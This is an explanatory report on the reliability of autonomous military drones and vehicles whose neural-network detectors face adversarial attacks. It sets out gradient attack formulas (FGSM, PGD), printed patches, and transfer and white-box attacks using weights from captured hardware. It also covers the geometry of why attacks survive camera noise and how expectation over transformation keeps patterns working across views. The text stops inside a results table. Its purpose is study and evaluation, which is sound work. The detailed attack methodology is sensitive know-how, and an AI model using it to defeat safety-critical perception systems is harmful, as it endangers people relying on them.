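# Reliability of autonomous military vehicles under adversarial attacks that persist in noisy conditions

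## Autonomous military vehicles and the attacks meant to fool them

An autonomous military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, ship or submersible that does part of its job without a person steering it. That part can range from holding a course to picking a target and flying into it. Many of these vehicles use machine learning to interpret what their sensors record. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images, radar returns or sonar returns, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels.

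Someone who understands networks of this kind can design a pattern that looks meaningless to a person but makes the network miss a truck, or report one where there is only grass. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. How much they affect a vehicle's reliability, the chance that it completes its task, depends largely on whether the pattern still works as the vehicle moves and the light and weather change.

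### Vehicles in use in 2026

Much of the public evidence about autonomy in combat comes from the war in Ukraine and mostly concerns aircraft. There, an operator usually flies a small drone using its camera feed and chooses a target, and an onboard module then steers the last stretch, where the radio link is most likely to fail. *Lethal algorithms*, by the weapons-technology specialist McAuliffe, describes one Ukrainian module that covers the final 500 metres, and a Ukrainian drone that reportedly hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link. Some of Russia's long-range Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed-136, carry seekers that do much the same.

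The Russian V2U attack drone has software that can select a target after launch. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The V2U had been in combat since February 2025. Examples from late that year had no hardware for outside communication, according to McAuliffe, so nobody could have steered them in flight.

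On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent it towards the station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks among other things, chose the final aim point, but the drone hit a building on the way. Tom's Hardware calls this fully autonomous targeting and McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy. Both descriptions fit, because people chose the place and software chose the object. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, as reported by the New York Times. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone had no remote-control antennas and carried a computing module and unencrypted files with terrain images and the categories of object to attack. The lack of antennas shows only that nobody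 was steering. The list of categories is stronger evidence that software chose the target, since a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need one. McAuliffe raises the possibility that Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut were only following a programmed route.

Ukraine also says it has used a drone in Crimea that picks its own targets, though that drone is not in mass production. No reliable counts exist, but McAuliffe estimates that drones with such AI functions make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched. Larger surveillance aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, fly set routes on autopilot while a crew on the ground interprets the video and controls any weapons. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain in the short and medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop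 an error and threaten its own side or civilians.

Ground robots make fewer decisions on their own. Most of those at the front carry supplies or a machine gun, evacuate the wounded, or lay mines, and an operator drives them by radio. Their autonomy is usually limited to following waypoints or the vehicle in front. Rough ground is hard to interpret because tall grass may hide a ditch or nothing at all, and a mistake can strand the vehicle.

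The degree of autonomy varies more at sea. Operators steer Ukraine's explosive boats, such as the Magura, over satellite links with live video. Experimental surface ships like the American Sea Hunter can make long passages and avoid other traffic on their own. Underwater vehicles have the least contact with people, since radio barely penetrates seawater. REMUS mine-hunting vehicles run preset survey patterns alone, and analysts often search the sonar images for mines only after recovering the vehicle. Navies increasingly want the vehicle to do this analysis on board.

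### From camera to motor

A drone might have to follow a truck along a road. Its camera turns light into a grid of brightness values thirty times a second. A typical detector works on a reduced frame of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values each, or about 1.2 million numbers.

The detector is a neural network that outputs candidate boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5. The detector keeps no example images, only the weights that training produced, and an attack exploits those weights. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such a computer compares the camera image with examples uploaded beforehand, but that description fits older template-matching seekers quite well, not neural detectors.

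A tracker then links the boxes across frames, so that the truck in frame 100 is treated as the same truck in frame 99. It usually combines a hand-written motion formula, which predicts where the truck should appear next, with a learned comparison of appearance. When the detector misses the truck, the tracker relies on predicted positions for perhaps 30 frames before dropping the track.

The planner uses the track, a map and the drone's own position to choose a path, for instance one that keeps the truck in the middle of the picture from 200 metres behind. The controller converts that path into motor speeds. As the drone moves, the camera gets a new view and the cycle repeats. Engineers traditionally wrote the planner and the controller by hand, as rules and feedback formulas. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reports that neural networks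 now frequently supplement or replace the hand-written controllers, and that some designs use one network to go straight from the image to the steering command.

A detector can miss a truck (a false negative) or report one where there is none (a false positive). A false negative in a single frame has almost no effect here, because the tracker fills the gap, but one that lasts for two seconds ends the pursuit. A false positive that persists may be worse, since the planner receives a box like any other and the controller, even when it works perfectly, flies the drone towards it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues add that later stages can amplify an error, for example when the vehicle merges data from several sensors or optimises its path around an obstacle that does not exist. The vehicle's failure rate can therefore be higher or lower than the detector's error rate.

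### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that the model's answer changes. Write x for the original image, f for the model and δ for the alteration, or perturbation. Then

x̃ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x̃) ≠ f(x).

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) sets out the problem in essentially this form. The double bars measure the size of the perturbation, and ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest size allowed. The subscript p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, so ε = 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 lets every value move by up to four steps, which a person would hardly notice. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest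 stay the same. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "bus" for a military truck.

Finding δ by trial and error would take very long, because random changes of that size rarely alter the answer. The attacker uses the gradient instead. During training, engineers compute a number called the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong, and the gradient tells them how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. They adjust the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker turns this around: the weights stay fixed, and the gradient now gives the response of the loss to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

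x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 and ε is 4. The attack changes the brightness to 124 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, or to 116 if darkening it does. Projected gradient descent, which Yan and Yin describe as the de facto effective gradient attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes the pixel outside the range 116 to 124, the method resets it to the nearest limit. In a targeted attack, the steps reduce the loss for the label the attacker wants. Other methods search for the smallest perturbation that works instead of fixing ε.

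The idea of adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, and reports that two research groups independently developed gradient-based methods in 2013.

An attacker in the field can't add four brightness steps to each pixel of a drone's camera image during flight, so they have to change the scene. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, optimised to make the model err, that can change brightness by any amount but covers only part of the view. Early cases in NIST's survey include printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs. Detectors proved harder to attack than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. This is because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes at different scales, and a pattern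 meant to hide a truck has to push the confidence scores of all the truck's boxes below the detection threshold.

A patch is often conspicuous. That counts against it if a person reviews the video. On a drone with no radio link, nobody does.

### What the attacker needs to know

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. NIST notes that researchers study this case mainly to test how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a cloud service, but can't query an enemy aircraft, which accepts no test images and returns no scores.

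The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, builds a white-box attack against it, and hopes the attack also works on the real target. It often does, apparently because models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between their answers. Success depends on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity, according to work that NIST cites.

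Defenders can learn about a drone's software from captured hardware. Ukrainian investigators recovered modules from wreckage and from intact test drones, and Tom's Hardware reports that none had encryption. A defender who knows the object categories knows what to disguise, but not which pattern would work. If the weights are stored unprotected on the same module, anyone who recovers an intact drone can mount a white-box attack on every other drone with the same software.

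In an older essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that adversarial patterns should worry armed forces even though they are unlikely to arise by accident in everyday life, since the tape on the stop sign has to sit in just the right place. Armed forces send robots to the places most dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings and time to prepare them. Danks proposed keeping a person involved, because patterns aimed at machines rarely fool people. This is sensible, but jamming can cut that person off, which is one of the main reasons to make drones autonomous.

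### Noise, jamming, spoofing and attacks on the model

Noise is variation in sensor data that nobody chose in order to fool the model. Every sensor has its own kinds.

| Sensor | Common sources of noise |
|---|---|
| Camera | Grain in low light, motion blur, vibration, glare, haze, rain, dust, video compression |
| Infrared | Targets and background at similar temperatures (often near dawn and dusk), sun-heated ground, humidity, uneven response across the detector |
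| Radar | Speckle (grain from many small echoes interfering), clutter from ground or waves, echoes by indirect paths |
| Lidar (ranging by laser) | Returns from rain, fog, snow or dust, strong sunlight, weak returns from dark or wet surfaces |
| Sonar | Shipping, waves, marine animals, the vehicle's own machinery, echoes from seabed and surface, sound bending between layers of water |
| Satellite navigation | Delays in the upper atmosphere, reflections from buildings and terrain, blocked satellites, receiver noise |

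In jamming, an opponent deliberately transmits enough energy on the right frequency to drown out a signal, so the drone loses its operator's commands or its satellite position. The receiver can usually detect the loss. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, such as a counterfeit satellite broadcast from which the receiver correctly calculates a wrong position. In an attack on the learned model, the sensor may work perfectly. For example, the camera accurately records a patch on a truck's roof, and the error arises only when the network interprets the image.

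The truck-following drone could encounter all four problems in one flight. Dust obscures the truck (noise), the control link drops out (jamming), the navigation receiver places the drone two kilometres east of its true position (spoofing), and a painted pattern makes the detector lose the truck (an attack on the model). Each problem needs a different fix. For example, a better receiver or antenna helps against jamming but not against the painted pattern.

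Spoofing and attacks on the model can overlap. For example, an opponent can spoof a lidar by firing laser pulses that create false points, and arrange those points so that the neural network classifies them as a vehicle. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues class satellite-navigation spoofing and physical attacks on radar and lidar as older problems with relatively mature defences. This may be true for road vehicles, but it fits less well with the front in Ukraine, where UNN describes active jamming of navigation, control links and data transmission as a main reason for adopting autonomy.

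An attack on a model also doesn't have to involve any mathematics. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports, much as crews elsewhere in Ukraine have painted trucks. NIST describes a similar civilian case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

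All these attacks happen after training, whereas in data poisoning the attacker adds or alters training samples so that the model learns the error.

In this report, a "stable attack" is an adversarial attack that keeps its effect when noise, viewpoint, light, weather or time changes. The term is not standard. Researchers more often call such attacks "robust", which is confusing because the same word describes models that resist attack, or "physically realizable", which in NIST's usage means only that someone can feasibly carry out the attack in the physical world. A printed patch on a truck that works only from one angle at noon is physically realizable but not stable, since it would soon stop fooling a drone circling the truck.

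## Why random noise and chosen perturbations act differently

A network can label a photograph correctly despite heavy random noise and still mislabel it after a chosen change too small to see. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured both effects on ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A simple gradient attack changed the label on 94.2% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For each of those images, the researchers then drew 2,000 samples of random noise, up to ten times as large as the attack in Euclidean (L2) norm. Only 2.5% of the images changed label under any of the 2,000 samples.

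Most of the explanation is geometry, and the same geometry shows what an attacker has to do to make an attack survive noise.

### Noise at a flat boundary

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every brightness value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-50, has D = 150,528 values. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. An image's margin, d, is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

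Suppose there are only two labels, "truck" and "no truck", and the boundary is flat. The classifier then computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b,

where w is a list of D weights, and answers "truck" when the score is positive. The margin is d = s(x)/‖w‖. The shortest attack runs straight at the boundary, along the direction u = w/‖w‖, and has length d.

Now add an independent random number to every brightness value, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Only the part of this noise that lies along u can change the answer, because sideways movement leaves the score as it was. That part is a weighted sum of the D random numbers, and since the squared weights in u add up to 1, the sum also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when the sum carries the image further than d towards the boundary, so

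P(error) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. The total length of the noise does depend on the number of pixels. It is the square root of D squared numbers that average σ² each, or about σ√D.

If the margin is d = 4σ, random noise causes an error with probability Φ(−4), about 0.003%, or one noisy copy in 32,000. A camera that delivers thirty frames a second with fresh noise in each would produce one wrong frame every 17 or 18 minutes, and the tracker would keep following the object through that frame. The attack works every time, although its length is only 4σ, roughly 1% of the noise's length of 388σ (σ times the square root of 150,528, the number of input values).

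Random noise with a σ of 10 brightness steps, on a scale of 0 to 255, makes a picture visibly grainy. But if the weights are of equal size, an attacker needs to change each value by only a tenth of a step. Stored images can hold only whole steps, but changing one value in ten by a full step has the same effect on the score.

Random changes push the score up at some pixels and down at others, so nearly all of their effect cancels. An attacker who has the gradient knows the sign of every weight and can make all the changes push the score the same way. This makes a perturbation about √D times as effective as random noise of the same length. The attacker's advantage grows with image size. In a typical detector's frame, which has 1.2 million values, the same 4σ attack is less than 0.4% as long as the noise.

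### How far an attack must overshoot

The same calculation applies to an image that has already crossed the boundary. Suppose the attacker pushes it a distance m into the wrong region, and the camera then adds noise. The attack fails only if the noise carries the image back by more than m, so

P(attack survives) = Φ(m/σ).

An attack that moves the image exactly to the boundary (m = 0) still works in 50% of noisy frames. An attack that moves it past the boundary by m = σ works in 84%, and one that moves it by m = 2σ works in 98%. At m = 4σ, the image is as far inside the wrong region as it originally was inside the right one, and noise reverses the attack in one frame out of 32,000.

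For pure sensor grain, then, an attack's stability is its overshoot measured in units of σ. A small overshoot is enough to make an attack stable. If the margin is 4σ, an attack of length 6σ survives in 98% of frames, and it is still only about 1.5% as long as the noise. Methods that search for the smallest perturbation that works produce the least stable attacks. Researchers like these methods because they measure a model's weakness precisely, but an attacker painting a truck has no reason to use them.

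Sutton and colleagues also prove that overshoot helps an attack work on other images in a simplified model with a linear classifier and a broad class of data distributions. If a perturbation pushes one image past the boundary by a fixed amount, the probability that it also flips the classification of another image of the same class approaches 1 as D grows. This would help a pattern stay effective from one video frame to the next. But the theorem assumes that the perturbation stays identical, whereas a pattern on a truck stretches, shrinks and darkens in a drone's video as the drone circles it.

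### Where a curved boundary breaks the formula

Real networks have curved boundaries, and even a slight curve can make the formula inaccurate. When the margin d is 4σ, the shortest attack moves the input by 4σ, but random noise typically moves it by 388σ, almost entirely parallel to the boundary. The formula therefore holds only if the boundary stays flat over a region about a hundred times wider than the margin.

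If a boundary curves equally in all directions, like part of a huge sphere of radius R, then noise that moves the image sideways by σ√D reaches a point where the boundary has shifted by about σ²D/2R. For the 224 by 224 image, this shift reaches σ when R is 75,000σ. That radius is nearly 200 times the length of the noise, so the surface would look flat up close. If the boundary bends towards the clean image, its effective margin against noise falls from 4σ to 3σ and the error rises to 0.13%. If it bends away, the effective margin rises to 5σ and the error drops to 0.00003%. The shortest attack has length 4σ in both cases.

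When the decision boundary bends away from the clean image, it wraps around the region of wrong answers. Random noise then seldom moves the clean image into that region, but it more easily moves an attacked image out, because sideways noise leads back to the correct label. In the extreme case, the region is a thin spike or small pocket that an attack can reach, but almost any disturbance moves the image back out.

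An early defence by Cao and Gong depended on such pockets. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes how it classified many noisy copies of each input (1,000 for small colour photographs) and took a majority vote. If the boundary were flat, the vote would not help, because most noisy copies of an attacked image would stay on the attacker's side for any m above zero. In practice, the vote stopped attacks that had barely crossed the boundary, but it failed once the attacker slightly raised the required lead of the wrong label over the runner-up, which amounts to overshooting. Randomized smoothing, a later defence, derives a guarantee from votes of this kind.

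### What errors in noise reveal

If margin and noise determine the error rate, the error rate should also reveal the margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula in this direction. When a share μ of noisy copies gets the wrong label, a flat boundary must lie at

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

In their example, the error rate is 1% under noise of σ = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, so an attack has to move the image that far. If an image had only three values, typical noise would be 0.17 long, shorter than the attack, and the attack's success would not be surprising. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, have 3,072 values, so typical noise is 5.54 long, more than twenty times the length of the attack.

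Ford and colleagues then checked real networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the larger collection used for ResNet-50. For each test image, they found the noise level that made the network misclassify 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the line that a flat boundary predicts. For one picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the errors in noise imply and that no strange boundary is needed to explain them.

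Part of the argument holds for boundaries of any shape. Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, where μ is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all the copies then lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. At an error rate of 0.003%, half the noisy copies are within 4σ of an error, whatever the network looks like. The limit applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean original, but a camera in the field delivers only noisy images. For the smallest perturbation that causes an error to be longer than 5 under heavy noise (σ = 0.6), a network's error rate in that noise would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵.

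Sutton and colleagues stress nearly the opposite point, that a network can pass a noise test and still be vulnerable to almost any attacker. They draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius r around an image with margin d and prove, again for a flat boundary, that

P(error) ≤ ½(1 − d²/r²)^(D/2).

For r = 10d and D = 150,528 this is below 10⁻³²⁸. No affordable number of samples would turn up an error.

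These results don't conflict, because the two groups used noise of very different lengths. Sutton and colleagues fixed the noise at a few times the length of the attack. Ford and colleagues raised it until errors appeared. For a flat boundary and a 224 by 224 image, one formula covers both:

| Length of the noise, as a multiple of the shortest attack | Margin | Share of noisy copies misclassified |
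|---|---|---|
| 10 (largest noise in the test by Sutton and colleagues) | 39σ | practically zero |
| 97 | 4σ | 0.003% |
| 167 (the 1% level that Ford and colleagues use) | 2.3σ | 1% |
| 388 | σ | 16% |

A tester who sees no errors under modest noise has learned very little about whether the network is safe. The tester can roughly estimate the margin from a few thousand samples by raising the noise until 1% of noisy copies fail and multiplying that σ by 2.3. This estimate assumes a flat decision boundary, and experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest how far off that assumption can be. On CIFAR-10 networks, noise ten times as long as the attack flipped about 41% of the vulnerable test images at least once in 2,000 tries. If the boundary were flat and at the distance of the attack, at most one image in 5,000 would flip. Part of the gap probably arises because the attack searched along a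 single gradient direction and so overestimated the margin. A true margin of a little over 60% of the attack's length would account for the 41%. On ResNet-50, 2.5% of images flipped. Their true margins would have to be less than a tenth of the attack's length to account for this, so curved boundaries are a more plausible cause there.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random noise does expose the weakness. If two classes touch with no gap between them, typical images lie so close to the boundary that the chance of noise flipping the label stays roughly constant as the number of pixels grows. A small gap between the classes is normally a good sign in a classifier, but it keeps random tests from revealing the vulnerability.

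Ford and colleagues found one network for which the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to attack fails completely. The network, trained on attacked images of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations well, apparently because it had learned to round every pixel to black or white. In Gaussian noise, however, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, so ranking the two by their errors in noise would have put the more attack-resistant one second.

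The papers do disagree about training with noise. Ford and colleagues report that it moderately improves resistance to attack, though less than adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Sutton and colleagues report no significant reduction in vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and a large drop in accuracy. The two groups used different amounts of noise. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, between zero and a maximum, so their training data included nearly clean images, and accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Sutton and colleagues kept the noise at a fixed strength, up to a standard deviation of about 0.58 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which would obscure most images.

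They also measured different things. Sutton and colleagues count an image as vulnerable if an attack of length 5 or less works, and their successful attacks had an average length of around 1, so a network's margins could double with little effect on that count. Most likely, noise training increases margins modestly, and a determined attacker can still overcome the increase.

### Weather and compression

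The derivation assumes that grain is independent at each pixel, but much of what degrades a drone's picture affects many pixels together, such as haze that brightens the whole frame. The standard deviation along u then changes from σ to √(uᵀΣu), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the disturbances at each pair of pixels vary together. A disturbance concentrated in a few directions can have little effect if the boundary lies elsewhere, or as much effect as a deliberate attack of the same length if it points straight at the boundary.

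In tests by Ford and colleagues, resistance to one kind of disturbance carried over poorly to others. At the most severe loss of contrast in a CIFAR-10 benchmark, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 55.3%. In the most severe fog, the figures were 76.6% and 44.2%. Another network, trained on noise, classified 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% when the same pictures had been JPEG-compressed, a change people can hardly see. A military drone may face fog and compressed video in the same flight, so good results with simulated noise are weak evidence that its detector will stay reliable.

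Earlier experiments found that ordinary real-world changes often disable adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues calculate that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label, and infer that natural changes affect a network differently from random ones. Pushing an adversarial pattern further past the decision boundary than necessary may therefore not be enough to keep it working from a new viewing angle, so attackers optimise patterns over many physical conditions at once.

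### Persistence under sampled noise

The overshoot m is easy to define for a flat boundary and hard to compute for a real network. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, replace it with something that anyone able to run the network can sample. They call an image x (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies gets the same label as x itself:

P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ, with x′ drawn from N(x, σ²I).

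Here C is the classifier and N(x, σ²I) is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ centred on x. The γ-persistence of x is the largest σ up to which this condition holds. The definition applies to both clean and attacked images. Bell and colleagues mostly set γ at 0.7 and find the persistence by bisection. For a flat boundary, the 0.7-persistence of an attacked image is about 1.9 times its overshoot.

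One experiment compared photographs of goldfinches with attacked versions that networks misclassified. For the network VGG16, the average persistence was 0.0146 for clean images and 0.0011 for attacked ones, so the clean images tolerated about 13 times as much noise. For the older AlexNet, they tolerated about three times as much.

On handwritten digits, the simplest networks reversed the usual pattern, and attacked images were more persistent than clean ones. With one fully connected layer, the design closest to the flat case, persistence was 0.93 for clean digits and 1.68 for attacked ones. With the strongest constraint on its weights during training, the figures were 1.92 and 12.22. Fooling these networks took such large changes that the attacked images lay deep in the wrong region, so a network that is harder to attack can face more stable attacks. Convolutional networks, the more complex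 type used for most image tasks, showed the usual pattern, with persistence of, for example, 0.81 for clean digits and 0.0865 for attacked ones.

Bell and colleagues looked for curvature in the boundary by measuring persistence along a straight line from one goldfinch image to its attacked version. Low persistence in the attacked image alone wouldn't show curvature, because it could also result from a small overshoot. If the boundary were flat, points equally far from it on either side would have equal persistence. Instead, persistence dropped abruptly at the crossing and stayed low, as it would if the boundary curved around the region of the wrong class. They argue from this drop and from the angles at which such lines cross the boundary that the number of dimensions can't fully explain adversarial weakness. The line is a single example, but the averages for VGG16 are consistent with it.

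Noise can remove the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. In one case, an attack had changed the goldfinch's label to "indigo bunting", another small bird. As the noise increased, that label faded quickly, "goldfinch" returned for a short range of noise levels, and then other labels replaced it. In some cases the correct label never ranked first again. An attacker who only wants a truck to go unrecognised may not care which wrong label the drone assigns, so persistence can understate how long such an attack stays useful. These attacks also weren't designed to withstand noise, and an attacker who includes noisy copies in the optimisation should do better.

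### Directional perturbation risk

Safety engineers often use adversarial attacks as a stress test, assuming that a network an attack can fool might also fail by accident. In the January 2026 preprint *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini tests that assumption by examining how much an attack depends on its exact direction.

Take an attack with direction v (scaled to length 1) and size r. Draw a random vector ξ from a Gaussian centred on κv, rescale it to size r, add it to the image and see whether the network errs. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that it does:

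R(x; v, κ, r) = P[ŷ(x + Π(ξ)) ≠ y], with ξ drawn from N(κv, I).

Here y is the correct label, ŷ is the network's prediction, and Π is the rescaling. The parameter κ sets how strongly the samples are biased towards the attack. At κ = 0, the samples are random noise of the same size as the attack. As κ grows, they approach the attack, and the risk approaches the attack's ordinary success rate. For intermediate values of κ, the cosine of the angle between a sample and the attack is about κ/√(D + κ²).

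Rossolini proposes κ = D^(1/4) as a reference level, just under 20 for a 224 by 224 image. At that level, the cosine between the samples and the attack is 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees, so they are almost perpendicular. The choice is partly empirical. In his tests, the images most at risk at this level were still largely those most at risk under plain noise, but the agreement was starting to weaken.

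He ran several attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 256 samples for each estimate of the risk. These are results for ResNet-50 with a limit of four brightness steps per value:

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference κ | κ needed for a risk of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 |

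Rossolini introduced the directional noisy attack, which averages the gradient at each step over ten noisy variants of the current perturbation. This steers the perturbation towards broad regions of error. The attack fooled the network on 99% of images, but its risk at the reference level was only about 0.11. Projected gradient descent succeeded every time but depended much more on its exact direction. A quarter of the samples caused errors only when their cosine similarity to the attack direction reached about 0.5. The older one-step method was a better guide to failures in noise than projected gradient descent, its stronger successor. On ViT-B, a newer transformer network, the directional noisy attack succeeded on 78% of images and had a risk of 0.045.

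These results suggest that the attack success rate is a poor estimate of how often a drone's detector will fail in ordinary camera grain. They are not evidence that the attacks are fragile, because rescaling shrinks the attacker's pattern to about 5% of its strength at the reference κ and fills the rest with noise, whereas a camera leaves the pattern on a truck at full strength and adds grain on top.

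An attack of length 20σ against a flat boundary with a margin of 4σ overshoots by 16σ, so camera noise of standard deviation σ will practically never undo it. Its directional risk at the reference level is still practically zero, because the pattern, shrunk to that level, moves the image only about 1σ towards the boundary.

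## How an attack survives changes of view, light and weather

Overshooting the decision boundary protects an attack against camera grain, but a change of viewpoint or light alters the pattern itself. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could keep working through such changes. Expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a pattern for many simulated conditions at once, largely settled the question.

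### Printed attacks and moving cameras

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether attacks designed as digital files still work on paper. They altered photographs to fool the image classifier Inception v3, without preparing the attacks for the camera. They then printed the photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, held roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Software cropped and straightened each picture.

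The destruction rate is the share of attacked images that the network labels correctly again after some change, in this case printing and photographing. It counts only images that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. With a limit of 16 brightness steps per value, the destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast gradient sign method and 72.2% for an iterative method that aims for the least likely label. Smaller perturbations survived less often, and the fast method's destruction rate rose to 61.1% with a limit of two steps.

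Kurakin and colleagues also ran a test using only attacks that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence as digital files. For the fast method, these attacks survived better, with a destruction rate of 5.1%, but for a basic iterative method the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The researchers suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels, which printing disrupts. A model's confidence in a wrong answer is therefore a poor guide to how much disturbance the attack can withstand.

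Fooling a phone held over a desk is easier than fooling a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car sees a stop sign from constantly changing distances and angles. They computed attacks against YOLO, a widely used detector, for 100 pictures of stop signs, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Among the signs that YOLO detected when clean, an iterative attack failed on 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. The 86% is based on only about 28 signs, because YOLO missed most of the clean ones at that distance.

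They then fixed poster-sized attacked signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others. A controller that took a majority vote over recent frames would still have stopped the car.

These experiments showed that an attack computed for one view fails when the camera moves, but nobody had yet computed an attack for many views. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether it could be done. They also conceded that their attack was inefficient because it tried to change all of YOLO's outputs, including the box coordinates, when only the "stop sign" score mattered.

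### Averaging over conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, supplied the missing method. Instead of maximising the attack's effect on one image, they maximise its average effect over a range of conditions:

maximise over x′:  E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖t(x′) − t(x)‖ ],  with t drawn from T.

Here x is the original picture or surface colouring and x′ is the attacker's version. Each t is one condition, such as "seen from 30 degrees to the left, in dim light, with some grain", and t(x′) is the image the camera would record. T is the range of conditions, with a probability for each, and E is the average over that range. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the label the attacker wants.

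The last term limits how different the result looks. It measures the difference between the two versions as the camera would record them, on a colour scale where equal distances look about equally large to people. λ sets the weight of this term relative to the attack's success. A computer can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a new sample of conditions and follows the average gradient across them.

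Because the method averages the logarithms of the probabilities, a single failure lowers a pattern's score sharply. Suppose one pattern gets a probability of 0.99 in two views and 0.01 in a third, while another gets 0.6 in all three. The first has a higher average probability (0.66 against 0.60) but a much lower average logarithm (−1.54 against −0.51), so the method selects the second, which works moderately well in every view.

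A stable attack usually requires a larger perturbation. In the flat-boundary model, suppose the margin is d in each of k views. If the same change to the pattern works in every view, a perturbation of length d is enough. If each view needs a change perpendicular to all the others, the attacker has to combine k changes, and the result has length d√k, or 10d for 100 views. Real views fall between these two cases because neighbouring angles need similar changes.

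Athalye and colleagues report the same tendency. On 1,000 flat images with modest changes of size, angle, brightness and grain, their attacks produced the chosen label in 96.4% of simulated conditions. On computer models of ten objects seen from any side, the rate was 83.4%, although the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so only part of the gap reflects the wider range of views.

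They then made two of the objects on a colour 3D printer. For these, they added simulated printing errors and stronger changes of light to the range. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

| Object | Chosen label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
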